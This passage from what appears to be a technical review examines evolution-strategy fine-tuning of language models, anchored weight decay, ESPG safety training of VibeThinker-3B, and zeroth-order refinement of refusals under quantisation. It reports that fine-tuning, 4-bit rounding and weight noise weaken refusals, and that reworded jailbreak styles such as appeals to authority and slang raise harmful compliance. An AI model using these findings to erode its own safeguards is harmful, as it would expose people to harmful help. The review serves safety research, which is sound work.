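Ba and colleagues' models moved only about a third as far as Abdi and colleagues' model. When Schweighofer and colleagues used a larger population to reduce the drift to the same level, the average loss disappeared, although they still trained on only 200 problems. The small training set alone therefore doesn't explain the forgetting. The drift formula fits the results better, although the benchmarks differ and each of the three population sizes had only three runs.

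The training task may matter too. With a population of 30, training the same model on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, lowered the other abilities by only 1.3 points on average, although the formula predicts the same drift. Trained on the same task, GRPO lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 10.1 points, compared with 0.3 for ES. Across all settings, however, the median change in other abilities was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO.

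Schweighofer and colleagues also argue that the forgetting is often temporary. In the Countdown run they plot, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over 300 rounds and then recovered completely. But an engineer cannot rely on a recovery. Over three runs, accuracy ended 8.2 points below the start on average, with a standard deviation of 9.0. On Llama 3.2 3B, it ended 12.6 points lower, with much less variation.

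### Anchored weight decay

A larger population limits the drift, but 256 copies take more than eight times as much computation to score as 30. Schweighofer and colleagues, most of whom work at the laboratory that first applied ES to whole language models, propose a cheaper remedy called anchored weight decay. It adds a second step to each round:

1. Make the usual ES update for round t, which gives the weights θ′.
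2. Pull the result back towards the starting weights: θ_t = θ′ − α·λ·l′(θ′ − θ₀).

Here θ₀ is the original model, θ′ − θ₀ is the drift so far, and λ sets the strength of the pull. The function l is a penalty on drift, and its slope l′ determines how the pull depends on distance. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards θ₀, which would gradually erase the pretrained model.

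Schweighofer and colleagues tested two penalties on how far weights drift from their starting values. The squared penalty, l(x) = x²/2, has slope x, so it pulls weights back more strongly the further they have drifted. At λ = 10 and α = 0.0005, it removes 0.5% of every weight's drift each round. The absolute penalty, l(x) = |x|, moves every weight back by the same amount, α·λ, which is 0.000005 at λ = 0.01. A weight that is already closer than this to its starting value returns to it exactly.

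The pull works because random steps and useful steps behave differently over time. A random step fades over a few hundred rounds and the next one is equally likely to point the other way, while the score keeps renewing the useful movement. For a weight that does not affect the score, the squared penalty makes the drift level off at about

α/√(2·α·λ·N) = 0.0005/√(2 × 0.005 × 30) ≈ 0.0009

This is less than half the 0.0020 that the weight would reach after 500 rounds without the pull, and close to the 0.0010 for a population of 128. Schweighofer and colleagues found that the total drift levelled off at about the same distance as with 128 copies.

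The table shows the gain on the trained task, followed by the average change on the six other tasks, in percentage points. All runs used 30 copies.

| Model and trained task | ES | ES, absolute penalty | ES, squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, Countdown | +45.3 / −5.2 | +44.3 / −0.9 | +43.8 / −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ProofWriter | +35.6 / −1.3 | +34.6 / −1.2 | +34.4 / −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Countdown | +46.9 / −4.4 | +45.0 / −1.8 | +44.6 / −0.7 |
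| Llama 3.2 3B, ProofWriter | +30.5 / −3.9 | +30.8 / −1.6 | +29.3 / −0.8 |

The squared penalty kept the average loss to one point or less in all four settings, and reduced the gain on the trained task by 1.2 to 2.3 points. Schweighofer and colleagues chose the values of λ in the first setting and used them unchanged in the others, which suggests that λ needs little tuning. With three runs per setting, no single row is conclusive. In the first row, the standard deviation of the average loss was 4.7 points without the pull and 2.4 with the squared penalty. But the change is in the same direction in every row.

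An average can also hide a loss in one ability. On Llama trained on ProofWriter, the squared penalty left the physical common sense score 4.5 points below the original model's, compared with 3.0 points for plain ES, though both figures varied widely between runs.

The extra step increased the running time by only 1–2%, because the program can keep the original weights in ordinary memory and load them one layer at a time. To choose λ, Schweighofer and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the trained task no longer suffers.

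Even with the pull, ES moved the weights more than ten times as far as GRPO did, but the model's outputs on the other tasks changed about as little as they did under GRPO. Distance is a useful warning sign when comparing ES runs, but a poor way to compare ES with GRPO.

### Whether refusals survive

None of these four studies measured refusals or any other safety behaviour. Schweighofer and colleagues say they have not tested whether anchored weight decay preserves alignment, and Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) describes safety properties as the next phase of the lab's research.

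The existing results are most useful for predicting how a safety correction would affect other abilities. The random walk does not depend on the objective, so training a model to refuse harmful requests should cause about as much drift as training it on Countdown with the same settings.

There is much less evidence about what happens to refusals when ES trains a model for something else. The closest measurement is IFEval, which tests how a model responds rather than what it knows, and ES slightly improved scores on it. But refusals may be easier to damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that gradient fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples could seriously weaken refusals. Even with the examples that conflicted least with safety training, more than 52% of attacks with harmful requests succeeded afterwards. The study concludes that general drift from harmless fine-tuning is enough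 to disrupt refusals. Random drift may do less harm than gradient fine-tuning over the same distance, as it did in Hoy and colleagues' tests of general abilities, but ES moves the weights much farther.

Because nearly all the drift is random, researchers could first test its effect on refusals without running ES. They could add noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to every weight of a safety-trained model and measure the unsafe rate, then repeat the test at 0.0009, the level that anchoring allows. If refusals failed even at the lower level, an equal pull on every weight would not protect them. An engineer could then include harmful requests in the score, or pull harder on the weights that matter most for refusals. An older method called elastic weight consolidation already does this kind of weighted pulling for ordinary tasks. The noise test would miss any damage from the small part of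 the update that is not random, so the trained model would still need its own safety evaluation.

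## Restoring safe behaviour in a reasoning model

The studies of forgetting trained models on puzzles and mathematics and then measured the side effects. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) made safety the objective. Their lab, Cognizant AI Lab, also developed anchored weight decay. Their method, ESPG (evolution strategies with a post-training guardrail), changes all the weights of a small reasoning model so that it refuses more harmful requests. In the main test, it removed about a third of the harmful responses and barely affected accuracy in mathematics. GRPO, a gradient method, achieved almost nothing with the same reward. But the setup of the comparison favours ESPG in several ways, and gradient methods have made other reasoning models safer.

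### Harm in the answer and in the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a trace, before it gives a final answer. Latif and colleagues found that this made Qwen3 models less safe, although one might expect it to help them notice that a request is harmful. Qwen3 is a family of open models with a thinking mode that users can switch on or off without changing the weights. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers from 47.1% to 52.8% in the model with 0.6 billion weights, from 31.7% to 40.8% with 1.7 billion, from 16.4% to 18.9% with 4 billion, and from 18.3% to 20.0% with 8 billion, though the last difference could be chance.

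Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, found the same pattern in the 8-billion-weight model on a different benchmark. Its safety score for questions about deception fell from 0.90 to 0.71 when thinking was turned on. However, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can improve reasoning without weakening safety.

A trace can contain harmful instructions even if the final answer is a refusal, and open models show the trace to the user. Latif and colleagues therefore use three unsafe rates, all scored by a language model acting as judge:

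- **Answer rate:** the share of final answers that give harmful help, leaving out responses with no final answer.
- **Any rate:** the share of responses in which the trace or the answer gives harmful help, with a separate verdict on each.
- **Full rate:** the share of responses that the judge calls unsafe after reading the trace and answer together.

The Qwen3 figures above are answer rates. The any rate rose by 5.2 to 13.4 points, a clearly significant increase at all four sizes.

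Missing answers can distort these measures. VibeThinker-3B, the model that Latif and colleagues later repaired, often repeated itself endlessly when it always chose the most probable next token. It reached a final answer for only 63.8% of requests in one benchmark, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, although an endless response is not a refusal. In the main test, which allowed some randomness in choosing tokens, the model finished 97% of its responses.

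### How ESPG works

VibeThinker-3B has about 3 billion weights and comes from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that it matches far larger models on competition mathematics. They describe many training stages, none devoted to safety.

ESPG trains the model on 30 requests, 15 harmful and 15 harmless. The original model had given unsafe answers to about half of the harmful ones. Each round works as follows:

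1. Make 30 copies of the model and add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 to their weights.
2. Give each copy its own random selection of ten training requests, along with a safety prompt, the "guardrail". The prompt tells the model to decide whether a request is safe, refuse it if it is harmful, and otherwise help.
3. Have Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model from Anthropic, grade each response. This judge sees the request and the response but not the guardrail.
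4. Turn the grades into rewards and average each copy's ten rewards.
5. Make the usual ES update with α = 0.0005, including an anchor of strength λ = 10 that pulls the weights back towards the original model.

Latif and colleagues ran 300 rounds and kept the version from round 150, which had the highest reward on 40 separate validation requests. They then removed the guardrail and tested the model.

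For a harmful request, the judge gives one grade to the answer (a) and another to the trace (t). A grade of 1 means no real harmful help and 5 means complete, usable help. For a harmless request, it grades only how helpful the answer is (h), from 1 for a refusal or a useless reply to 5 for a fully helpful one. The reward r is

r = 0.75·(5 − a)/4 + 0.25·(5 − t)/4 for a harmful request

r = (h − 1)/4 for a harmless request

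A response without a final answer earns 0. If a response to a harmful request has no trace, the answer's grade counts fully.

Suppose the model refuses a harmful request (a = 1) but sketches part of the requested instructions in its trace (t = 3). The reward is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, slightly below the 1 for a refusal with a clean trace. A helpful answer to a harmless request with a small gap (h = 4) gets 0.75, while refusing that request gets 0. With equal numbers of both kinds of request, a model that refuses everything averages 0.5, as does one that helps fully with everything, so the model has to tell the two kinds apart to score higher.

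Each copy's score is rough because it averages only ten responses. In the GRPO run, single rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.33. With that spread, chance alone would make the average of ten vary by about 0.10 from copy to copy, so the search relies on many rounds to average out the errors.

The guardrail makes safe responses common enough to reward during the search. Without it, every copy might respond unsafely to the hardest requests, and the scores would give the search no direction. Latif and colleagues removed it for the test because people who download an open model can leave out any safety prompt. Lyu and colleagues had recommended the reverse in 2024, fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is in use.

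Safer behaviour under the guardrail would not necessarily last after its removal, since a model could just learn to follow the guardrail more closely. Latif and colleagues did one training run without the guardrail, but report it only up to round 50, when the unsafe rate was 16.3%. That is too early to compare with ESPG at round 150.

### Results on VibeThinker-3B

The test used 200 harmful requests, half from each of two public safety benchmarks, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench. Each model gave eight responses to every request. MATH-200 is a set of 200 competition problems. The intervals come from resampling the requests.

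| Model | Unsafe answers | Unsafe responses (full rate) | Change in full rate, in points (95% interval) | MATH-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B, original | 16.6% | 15.4% | – | 93.0% |
| ES without anchor | 14.9% | 13.8% | −1.7 (−3.9 to +0.4) | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 10.4% | 9.9% | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 16.4% | 15.2% | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) | 88.0% |

Only ESPG clearly improved safety. It lowered the rate of unsafe responses from 8.3% to 4.6% on AILuminate and from 22.6% to 15.3% on SORRY-Bench.

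Sampling several responses per request matters because single responses gave contradictory results. Latif and colleagues twice tested the same models with one response per request. In one test, the GRPO-trained model gave 20 unsafe responses and the original model gave 14. In the other, after repeated judging, the GRPO-trained model gave 11 and the original gave 20. Tiny numerical differences between the two tests had changed a token partway through most responses.

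The judge's verdicts weren't fully consistent either. For the original model, it rated 41 responses safe as a whole but their final answers unsafe. If every response with at least one unsafe verdict is counted as unsafe, the unsafe rates are 18.0% for the original, 15.9% for ES, 11.4% for ESPG and 17.9% for GRPO, so the inconsistency doesn't explain ESPG's lead.

On MATH-200, ESPG solved one problem fewer than the original model, while GRPO solved ten fewer. GRPO failed on 16 problems that the original solved, and 14 of those responses were unfinished, with no final answer. The difference between GRPO and the original could be due to chance (p = 0.052). Latif and colleagues did not test programming or instruction following, which VibeThinker-3B is also good at.

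They describe the result as restoring safety, and compare it with the 10.5% unsafe rate of Qwen2.5-3B, which they treat as the model before reasoning training. But Xu and colleagues state that they trained VibeThinker-3B from a different model, the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The safety of that model is therefore unknown, and ESPG may have taught VibeThinker-3B to refuse requests that it had never learned to refuse.

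### Reworded requests

Latif and colleagues also tested whether the model still refused a harmful request when they expressed it differently. SORRY-Bench has 20 such styles, including slang, appeals to authority, ciphers and translations. The scores measure how often responses fulfil the request, as classified by the benchmark's own judge, a version of the small open model Mistral 7B.

| Model | Original wording | Average of 20 styles | Most effective style |
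|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B, original | 38.5% | 29.0% | 58.8% (appeal to authority) |
| VibeThinker-3B after ESPG | 19.0% | 14.3% | 23.4% (slang) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 21.0% | 58.5% (logical appeal) |

This is the best evidence that ESPG did more than satisfy the judge used in training, because a different model gave the scores. The improvement also held against persuasion that worked on much stronger models. However, Latif and colleagues added the ESPG measurements later and don't confirm that the decoding settings matched. They also report that slang raised the rate by 5.7 points, but the two rates in the row differ by only 4.4, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

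Low scores on the ciphers may mean only that the model failed to decode the request or write in the cipher. A model that refused everything would also score zero in every style, so interpreting these results requires a test of harmless requests.

No test has established whether ESPG makes the model refuse harmless requests. Latif and colleagues asked 32 harmless questions, but they scored refusals as safe, and 15 of the questions came from the training set. The reward does penalise refusing harmless requests, and the model still answers mathematics problems. The harder cases are harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. XSTest, a benchmark for such refusals, would show whether ESPG had made the model refuse these requests.

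### Other weaknesses in the evidence

Latif and colleagues trained one model, once with each method. This matters most for the claim that anchoring improved safety. ESPG's unsafe rate was 3.8 points lower than unanchored ES's (interval 1.6 to 6.1 points), but the interval accounts only for variation from the choice of test requests. Another pair of training runs could give a different gap.

The theory gives no strong reason to expect a gap this large. By round 150, plain ES should move a typical weight about 0.0011 at random, and anchoring should reduce this to about 0.0008. But anchoring also reduces useful changes. The formulas in the study's appendix imply that it would shorten useful movement by 29% and random movement by 28% if the useful direction stayed the same throughout. Anchoring could still help in a real model, where the useful direction changes during training. Repeating both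 runs with a few different seeds would test this directly.

The same judge provided the training reward and scored the main test, using nearly the same definition of a safe response. Over 300 rounds, ESPG received about 3,000 grades for each training request, so it had many chances to fit that judge's particular tendencies. In a separate comparison, three judges graded the same responses. A newer Claude Opus rated 11% unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Haiku 23%. They ranked different models in similar order, so differences between models are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. But Latif and colleagues did not have another judge rescore the main comparison.

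The test requests were not entirely new either, because the researchers had used them to evaluate earlier versions, though never for training. After two runs of about 100 rounds showed no effect on these requests, the researchers raised the length to 300 rounds. Using the test set to guide such a choice can make the final result look better than it would on fresh requests.

Outsiders can't easily check the training because the trained weights are not public and the published code contains an older version of the weight-update program that lacks the anchoring functions. The researchers did publish the individual verdicts behind the main results.

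### Why GRPO learned so little

GRPO used the same reward, judge and guardrail, but 1,000 training requests instead of 30. Latif and colleagues enlarged the set because smaller ones did not work. In exploratory runs with 100 requests or fewer, the GRPO-trained model's final unsafe rate was between 19.5% and 23.7%. The rate was 17.4% with 500 requests and 15.2% with the full set.

They attribute this to how GRPO compares the eight responses to each request. If all eight are refusals with clean traces, each scores 1 and the group gives no direction for the update. The guardrail makes this more likely. If a request leads to an unsafe response 30% of the time, only 6% of groups contain eight safe responses, but this rises to 66% if the guardrail lowers the chance to 5%. ES compares copies of the model by their average scores over ten requests, so ties are rare.

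This explanation is plausible, but Latif and colleagues did not record how many groups tied. Ties also can't fully explain the result. A tied group does not change the model, apart from the penalty for drifting, yet the models trained on small sets ended with higher unsafe rates than the original's 15.4%. Perhaps the few requests that still produced differences dominated the training. The settings of these exploratory runs are not fully documented, so they may also have differed in other ways.

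The main GRPO run had further disadvantages. Its training set contained 800 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, and the original model had given unsafe answers to only 217 of the harmful requests. GRPO used eight requests per round, or 1,200 by round 150, so only about 260 would have been requests that the original model had answered unsafely. With so few harmless requests, a model that refused everything would earn an average reward of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an even split, which weakens the incentive to tell the two kinds apart. Latif and colleagues also describe the GRPO settings as conservative, and the model's outputs drifted very little during training.

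Xu and colleagues used a known remedy for tied groups when they trained VibeThinker-3B. Before each stage of reinforcement learning, they removed the problems that the model always or never solved. During training, they gave the most weight to problems that it solved about half the time. A safety version could favour requests whose eight rewards differ most. Latif and colleagues compared ESPG with GRPO without such a filter, so their result is weak evidence of how well a carefully designed gradient method would do.

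### Whether the search had to be gradient-free

The judge's grades have no derivative, but a policy gradient does not need one, so ESPG's reward does not require a gradient-free method.

Jia and colleagues trained two reasoning models with a policy gradient and a scalar reward from a separate reward model. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 26% to 66%, and Qwen3 8B from 40% to 58%. Accuracy on competition mathematics from 2024 rose slightly, from 46.3% to 49.5% for the distilled model and from 74.2% to 75.2% for Qwen3 8B. GPT-4o judged the refusals, not the reward model used in training. The benchmarks did not test harmless requests either, and the models and tests differ too much from ESPG's to rank the methods. But a policy gradient can improve safety from such a reward without reducing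 accuracy in mathematics, as it did for both models.

*InvThink* (2025) comes closer to ESPG's objective. It trains with GRPO and a safety reward, and one version subtracts 0.3 from the reward whenever the model refuses a request that the judge labels safe. This penalty targets the refusal of harmless requests, which ESPG did not test, and the study measures its effect with XSTest.

Simpler gradient methods may be enough. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) trains a small adapter on examples of direct refusals. In models with 7 and 14 billion weights, this made the models as safe as training all the weights did and kept their reasoning close to the original level. *ThinkSafe* (2026) tells the model to refuse harmful requests, using an instruction much like ESPG's guardrail. It then trains the model on the resulting reasoning and refusals, along with the model's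 normal responses to harmless requests, so that it learns to respond safely without the instruction.

ESPG needs no memory for backpropagation, and it improved a model with only 30 training requests, but neither advantage was decisive here. GRPO's training step fit on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while seven others generated responses. Latif and colleagues also had no trouble collecting 800 harmful requests, which are easy to find in public benchmarks. Needing few examples would be more valuable for a specialised danger where experts have to write every request.

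The total computation was similar, but ESPG generated far more text:

| Over 300 rounds | ESPG | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses generated | 90,000 | 19,200 |
| Tokens generated | 59.8 million | 14.3 million |
| Operations per token, for N weights | 2N | 10N |
| Total operations | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ |

These totals exclude the judge's grading. A harmful request needs two grades, one for the trace and one for the answer, and a harmless request needs one. If every response had both parts, ESPG would need about 135,000 grades and GRPO about 35,000. With a large commercial model as judge, the extra grading could easily outweigh ESPG's small saving in operations. GRPO took 5.7 hours, but Latif and colleagues did not record ESPG's running time or the cost of judging.

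Comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA and other gradient methods on the same data and budget remain future work. A fair test of GRPO would use the same balance of harmful and harmless requests as ESPG, drop requests that produce identical rewards, and allow both methods the same number of grades from the judge.

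## Making safety training survive small changes to the weights

A model that refuses harmful requests in its developer's tests may refuse fewer of them after small changes to its weights. Users routinely make such changes when they quantise a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu et al., May 2026) proposes adding a few zeroth-order (gradient-free) steps after ordinary safety training to make refusals hold up better. These steps score slightly perturbed copies of the model, so they measure safety under the kind of small weight changes that refusals have to survive. However, the reported gains are small, and gradient methods can also optimise for safety under such changes.

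### How much small changes weaken refusals

Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to refuse harmful requests, on about 300 such requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They repeated the test after rounding the weights to 4 bits, adding Gaussian noise to the weights, or adding noise to the activations (the intermediate numbers that pass between layers). Two classifiers judged whether each response was harmful, and a third measure counted every response that did not open with a standard refusal phrase. All figures are percentages.

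| Change to the model | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 | 67.8 |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 | 65.3 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7 | 37.0 | 41.3 | 56.0 |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 | 64.9 |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 | 59.9 |
| Activation noise, 8% | 20.3 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 60.6 |
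| Activation noise, 12% | 23.3 | 62.7 | 56.0 | 51.8 |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits doubled the unsafe rate but reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks by only 2.5 points. Adding noise to the weights damaged ordinary abilities about as much as it damaged refusals.

The three measures disagree most when the model is badly damaged. With 4-bit weights and activations, a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, could barely write coherent text. The HarmBench classifier rated none of its responses harmful, Llama Guard 3 rated 72% unsafe, and no response opened with a refusal phrase. The HarmBench classifier therefore comes closest to measuring whether a model gives harmful help, and the highest figures in the other columns may be partly due to incoherent text.

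Milder changes moved the unsafe rate of Qwen2-7B-Instruct in both directions. As measured by the HarmBench classifier, the rate was 29.7% before any change and 27.7% with 4-bit weights. Weight noise raised it to 31.4% at σ = 1 but lowered it to 24.9% at σ = 2, and the strongest activation noise raised it to 33.9%. Other studies also find that the effect depends on the model. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts at 4 bits, while Qwen3-4B refused fewer harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken or strengthen refusals.

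There is also evidence that refusals tolerate a good deal of random noise in the weights. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" for the region around a model's weights in which it stays safe. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes safety as collapsing abruptly outside these basins. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. They concluded with 99% confidence that noise of σ = 0.01 leaves the model's safety score intact in more than 90% of random directions. A Mistral model had a much smaller basin.

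The noise levels in the table must use a different unit, because a standard deviation of 2 would be far larger than the weights themselves. If the unit is thousandths, the strongest noise in the table is one fifth as strong as the noise Qwen2.5-7B tolerated. Both results can still be right. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already complied with one in ten HarmBench requests, so it may have been close to complying with others.

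On the same assumption, 500 rounds of ES without an anchor would also move a typical weight at random by about σ = 2. The rise from 10.7% to 16.7% therefore gives a rough idea of how such a run could affect refusals that its score doesn't measure.

### Why averaging over neighbours could help

Let f be the loss on safety data. Liu and colleagues define the robustness gap as the average rise in this loss when noise of size ρ hits the weights:

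Rob_ρ(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

where v holds an independent standard normal draw for each weight. A model with a small gap behaves about as safely after the noise as before.

Consider a single weight x and a valley-shaped loss f(x) = c + ½·a·x², where a is the curvature. The gap is ½·a·ρ². With ρ = 0.1, a narrow valley and a wide one compare as follows:

| Valley | Curvature a | Loss at the bottom | Gap | Average loss under noise |
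|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wide | 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.105 |

Zeroth-order methods and evolution strategies (ES) minimise the average loss over nearby weights, so they favour wide valleys in the loss, whereas training that minimises only the loss at the current weights favours narrow ones.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, extend this to many weights. For small noise, the average loss is approximately

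E[f(θ + ρv)] ≈ f(θ) + (ρ²/2)·tr(H)

where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A zeroth-order method therefore penalises curvature without ever computing it. In a small test problem where many solutions were equally good, gradient descent left the curvature almost unchanged while the zeroth-order method reduced it. The effect vanished as the perturbations shrank towards zero. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the method approaches the flattest of the best solutions, but only for convex losses and with a bound on the number of steps that grows with the fourth power of the number of weights. For a language model, that proof gives no idea of what ten steps can achieve.

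### The origin of the idea in evolution strategies

The earlier observation that ES favours robust weights comes from Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (GECCO 2018). They used ES, a genetic algorithm and the policy-gradient method TRPO to train controllers that make a simulated humanoid walk. They then took ten controllers with similar scores from each method and made 1,000 copies of each, adding noise to the weights at σ = 0.02. Robustness was the median score of the copies divided by the score of the original. The ES controllers were significantly more robust than those from the other two methods, but ES had also trained with noise of σ = 0.02, so the test favoured it. TRPO came second, ahead of the genetic algorithm, even though it adds no noise to the weights during training.

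Lehman and colleagues suggested that robust networks might need less numerical precision, which is the property that quantisation requires, but they did not test this.

In one of their two-variable examples, the score is high on a ring and zero in the hole at its centre. With large noise, ES settled in the middle of the hole, because most of the surrounding copies scored well. A search over model weights could likewise return an unsafe model surrounded by safe ones, so an engineer needs to test the final weights as well as their neighbours.

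*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that ES and ordinary slope estimation become the same as the number of weights grows, and that both follow the ordinary gradient when the noise scale σ is small. Any benefit in robustness would therefore require noise large enough for curvature to matter.

### Three stages of training

Liu and colleagues combine gradient training with zeroth-order refinement:

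1. Train the model for 100 steps of ordinary gradient descent on 800 safety examples.
2. Add noise to one layer at a time and measure how much the safety loss rises. Do the same with quantisation. Add the two rises, with a factor λ to weight the second, and select the layers with the highest totals.
3. Take ten zeroth-order steps using the two-point estimate, perturbing and changing only the selected layers.

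In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the second stage selected layers 12, 24, 29 and 31, and in Qwen2-7B-Instruct it selected three layers. Common pruning scores, which estimate each weight's importance, picked mostly different layers.

Liu and colleagues state that safety training with only zeroth-order steps is ineffective because these steps converge more slowly and less stably than gradient steps. They support this with a bound on the step size, not with a measured comparison. The claim is consistent with the earlier calculation that a random direction in billions of dimensions contains very little of the gradient.

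### What one refinement step can guarantee

The main theorem concerns a single zeroth-order step. It assumes that gradient training has fully converged, so the gradient of f is exactly zero, and that the gradient changes by at most h per unit of distance. The search must also use perturbations of the same size ρ as the noise in the robustness gap. Let G be the length of the gradient of the averaged loss, V the mean squared length of the zeroth-order estimate, and η the step size. The proof has three parts:

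1. The averaged loss falls by at least ηG² − ½hη²V in expectation.
2. The ordinary loss starts from a point with no slope, so it can fall by at most ½hη²V.
3. The gap is the difference between the two losses, so it shrinks by at least ηG² − hη²V. This is positive if η is below G²/(hV).

Under this condition the averaged loss itself falls too, so the gap does not close merely because the unperturbed model gets worse.

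The theorem needs G to be above zero, but G is zero at the bottom of a symmetrical valley. No small step can widen the narrow valley in the example above, but the step does help where the valley is lopsided. Suppose the curvature is 100 to the left of the bottom and 1 to the right. With ρ = 0.1, the gap at the bottom is 0.25. Moving 0.1 to the right reduces the gap to 0.04 and raises the ordinary loss by only 0.005. Averaging over neighbours pushes the weight to the right because copies that land on the steep side score so badly.

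The guaranteed improvement is tiny in a large model. As calculated earlier, V is at least about d·G², where d is the number of weights being searched, so the step size must stay below roughly 1/(h·d). Searching only four layers of Llama-3-8B makes d about nine times smaller, but that still leaves almost a billion weights. The theorem shows only that a small enough step helps on average, not that ten steps make a noticeable difference. Also, 100 steps of training are unlikely to reach a point where the slope is zero.

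### What the refinement changed

These are the unsafe rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in percent, according to the HarmBench classifier:

| Change to the model | Original | After gradient training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 16.7 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| Activation noise, 8% | 20.3 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
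| Activation noise, 10% | 25.7 | 21.1 | 19.9 |

Most of the improvement came from gradient training. With 4-bit weights, it cut the unsafe rate by more than half, and refinement did not lower the rate further by this measure. The largest reduction from refinement in the table is 2.3 points, or seven requests out of 300. Llama Guard 3 showed a larger reduction, from 25.0% to 17.7%, with 4-bit weights and activations.

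Gradient training had lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks from 67.8% to 66.5%, and refinement hardly changed it. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the model refused harmless requests more often.

Some of the gains may be chance. In a version without layer selection, refinement left the unperturbed model almost exactly as it was, with the same unsafe rate on all three measures. Yet after rounding to 4 bits, its unsafe rate was 6.7%, compared with 9.0% without refinement. Rounding can magnify a tiny change, because a weight close to the boundary between two levels may land on either side. Three further versions refined different sets of layers, and they too were nearly identical before rounding:

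| Layers refined | Unsafe rate before rounding | Unsafe rate with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Most sensitive to noise and quantisation | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Chosen by the pruning score SNIP | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Chosen by the pruning score WANDA | 7.0 | 13.7 |

The version with no layer selection did best here, which weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that the advantage over the pruning scores supports their way of choosing layers. The spread of seven points among such similar models also suggests that the details of rounding matter a lot. A simple control would be to move the trained model the same distance in several random directions, round each copy and measure how much the unsafe rates vary.

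The result for weight noise raises a similar doubt. The three versions that refined only selected layers all had an unsafe rate of 10.7% at σ = 2, even though they changed different layers, while refining all the layers left the rate at 12.0%. The settings list a lower-precision file format only for the versions with selected layers. That format, or a different draw of the test noise, might explain the lower rate just as well as refinement.

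One experiment addresses whether the extra training alone explains the results. Training for 110 steps, with the last ten zeroth-order, gave lower average unsafe rates under every perturbation than using gradients for all 110. The number of steps is therefore an unlikely explanation, but luck in rounding could still explain the results.

On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, gradient training lowered the unsafe rate from 29.7% to 11.0%, and refining all the layers did not change it further. With 4-bit weights, refinement lowered the rate from 8.7% to 7.7%. Refinement also lowered the rate from 13.9% to 11.7% with the strongest activation noise, but raised it from 13.3% to 13.9% with weight noise of σ = 1.5.

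Refinement took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for gradient training, and used about a third as much memory. It was faster because it had only ten steps, though each took about 15 seconds, compared with 11 for a gradient step. An engineer still needs a machine with enough memory for gradient training, since that has to come first.

### Gradient methods that seek flat regions

Finding weights with safe neighbours does not require a gradient-free method. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes the gradient, moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes a second gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours regions where even the worst nearby point has a low loss. Training with noise is simpler still:

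θ ← θ − α∇f(θ + ρv)

Zhang and colleagues point out that this update minimises the same neighbourhood average as the zeroth-order method. It uses the full gradient at each step instead of the slope along one random line.

Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with SAM or noise training, so their experiments cannot show that the steps had to be gradient-free, and related results give reason to doubt it. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million weights, plain gradient descent usually ended with lower curvature, lower loss and higher accuracy than the zeroth-order method. Chen and colleagues trained a model of 127 million weights from scratch with gradients computed at noisy weights. It withstood noise better than a conventionally trained model and lost less ability in later fine-tuning than one trained with SAM.

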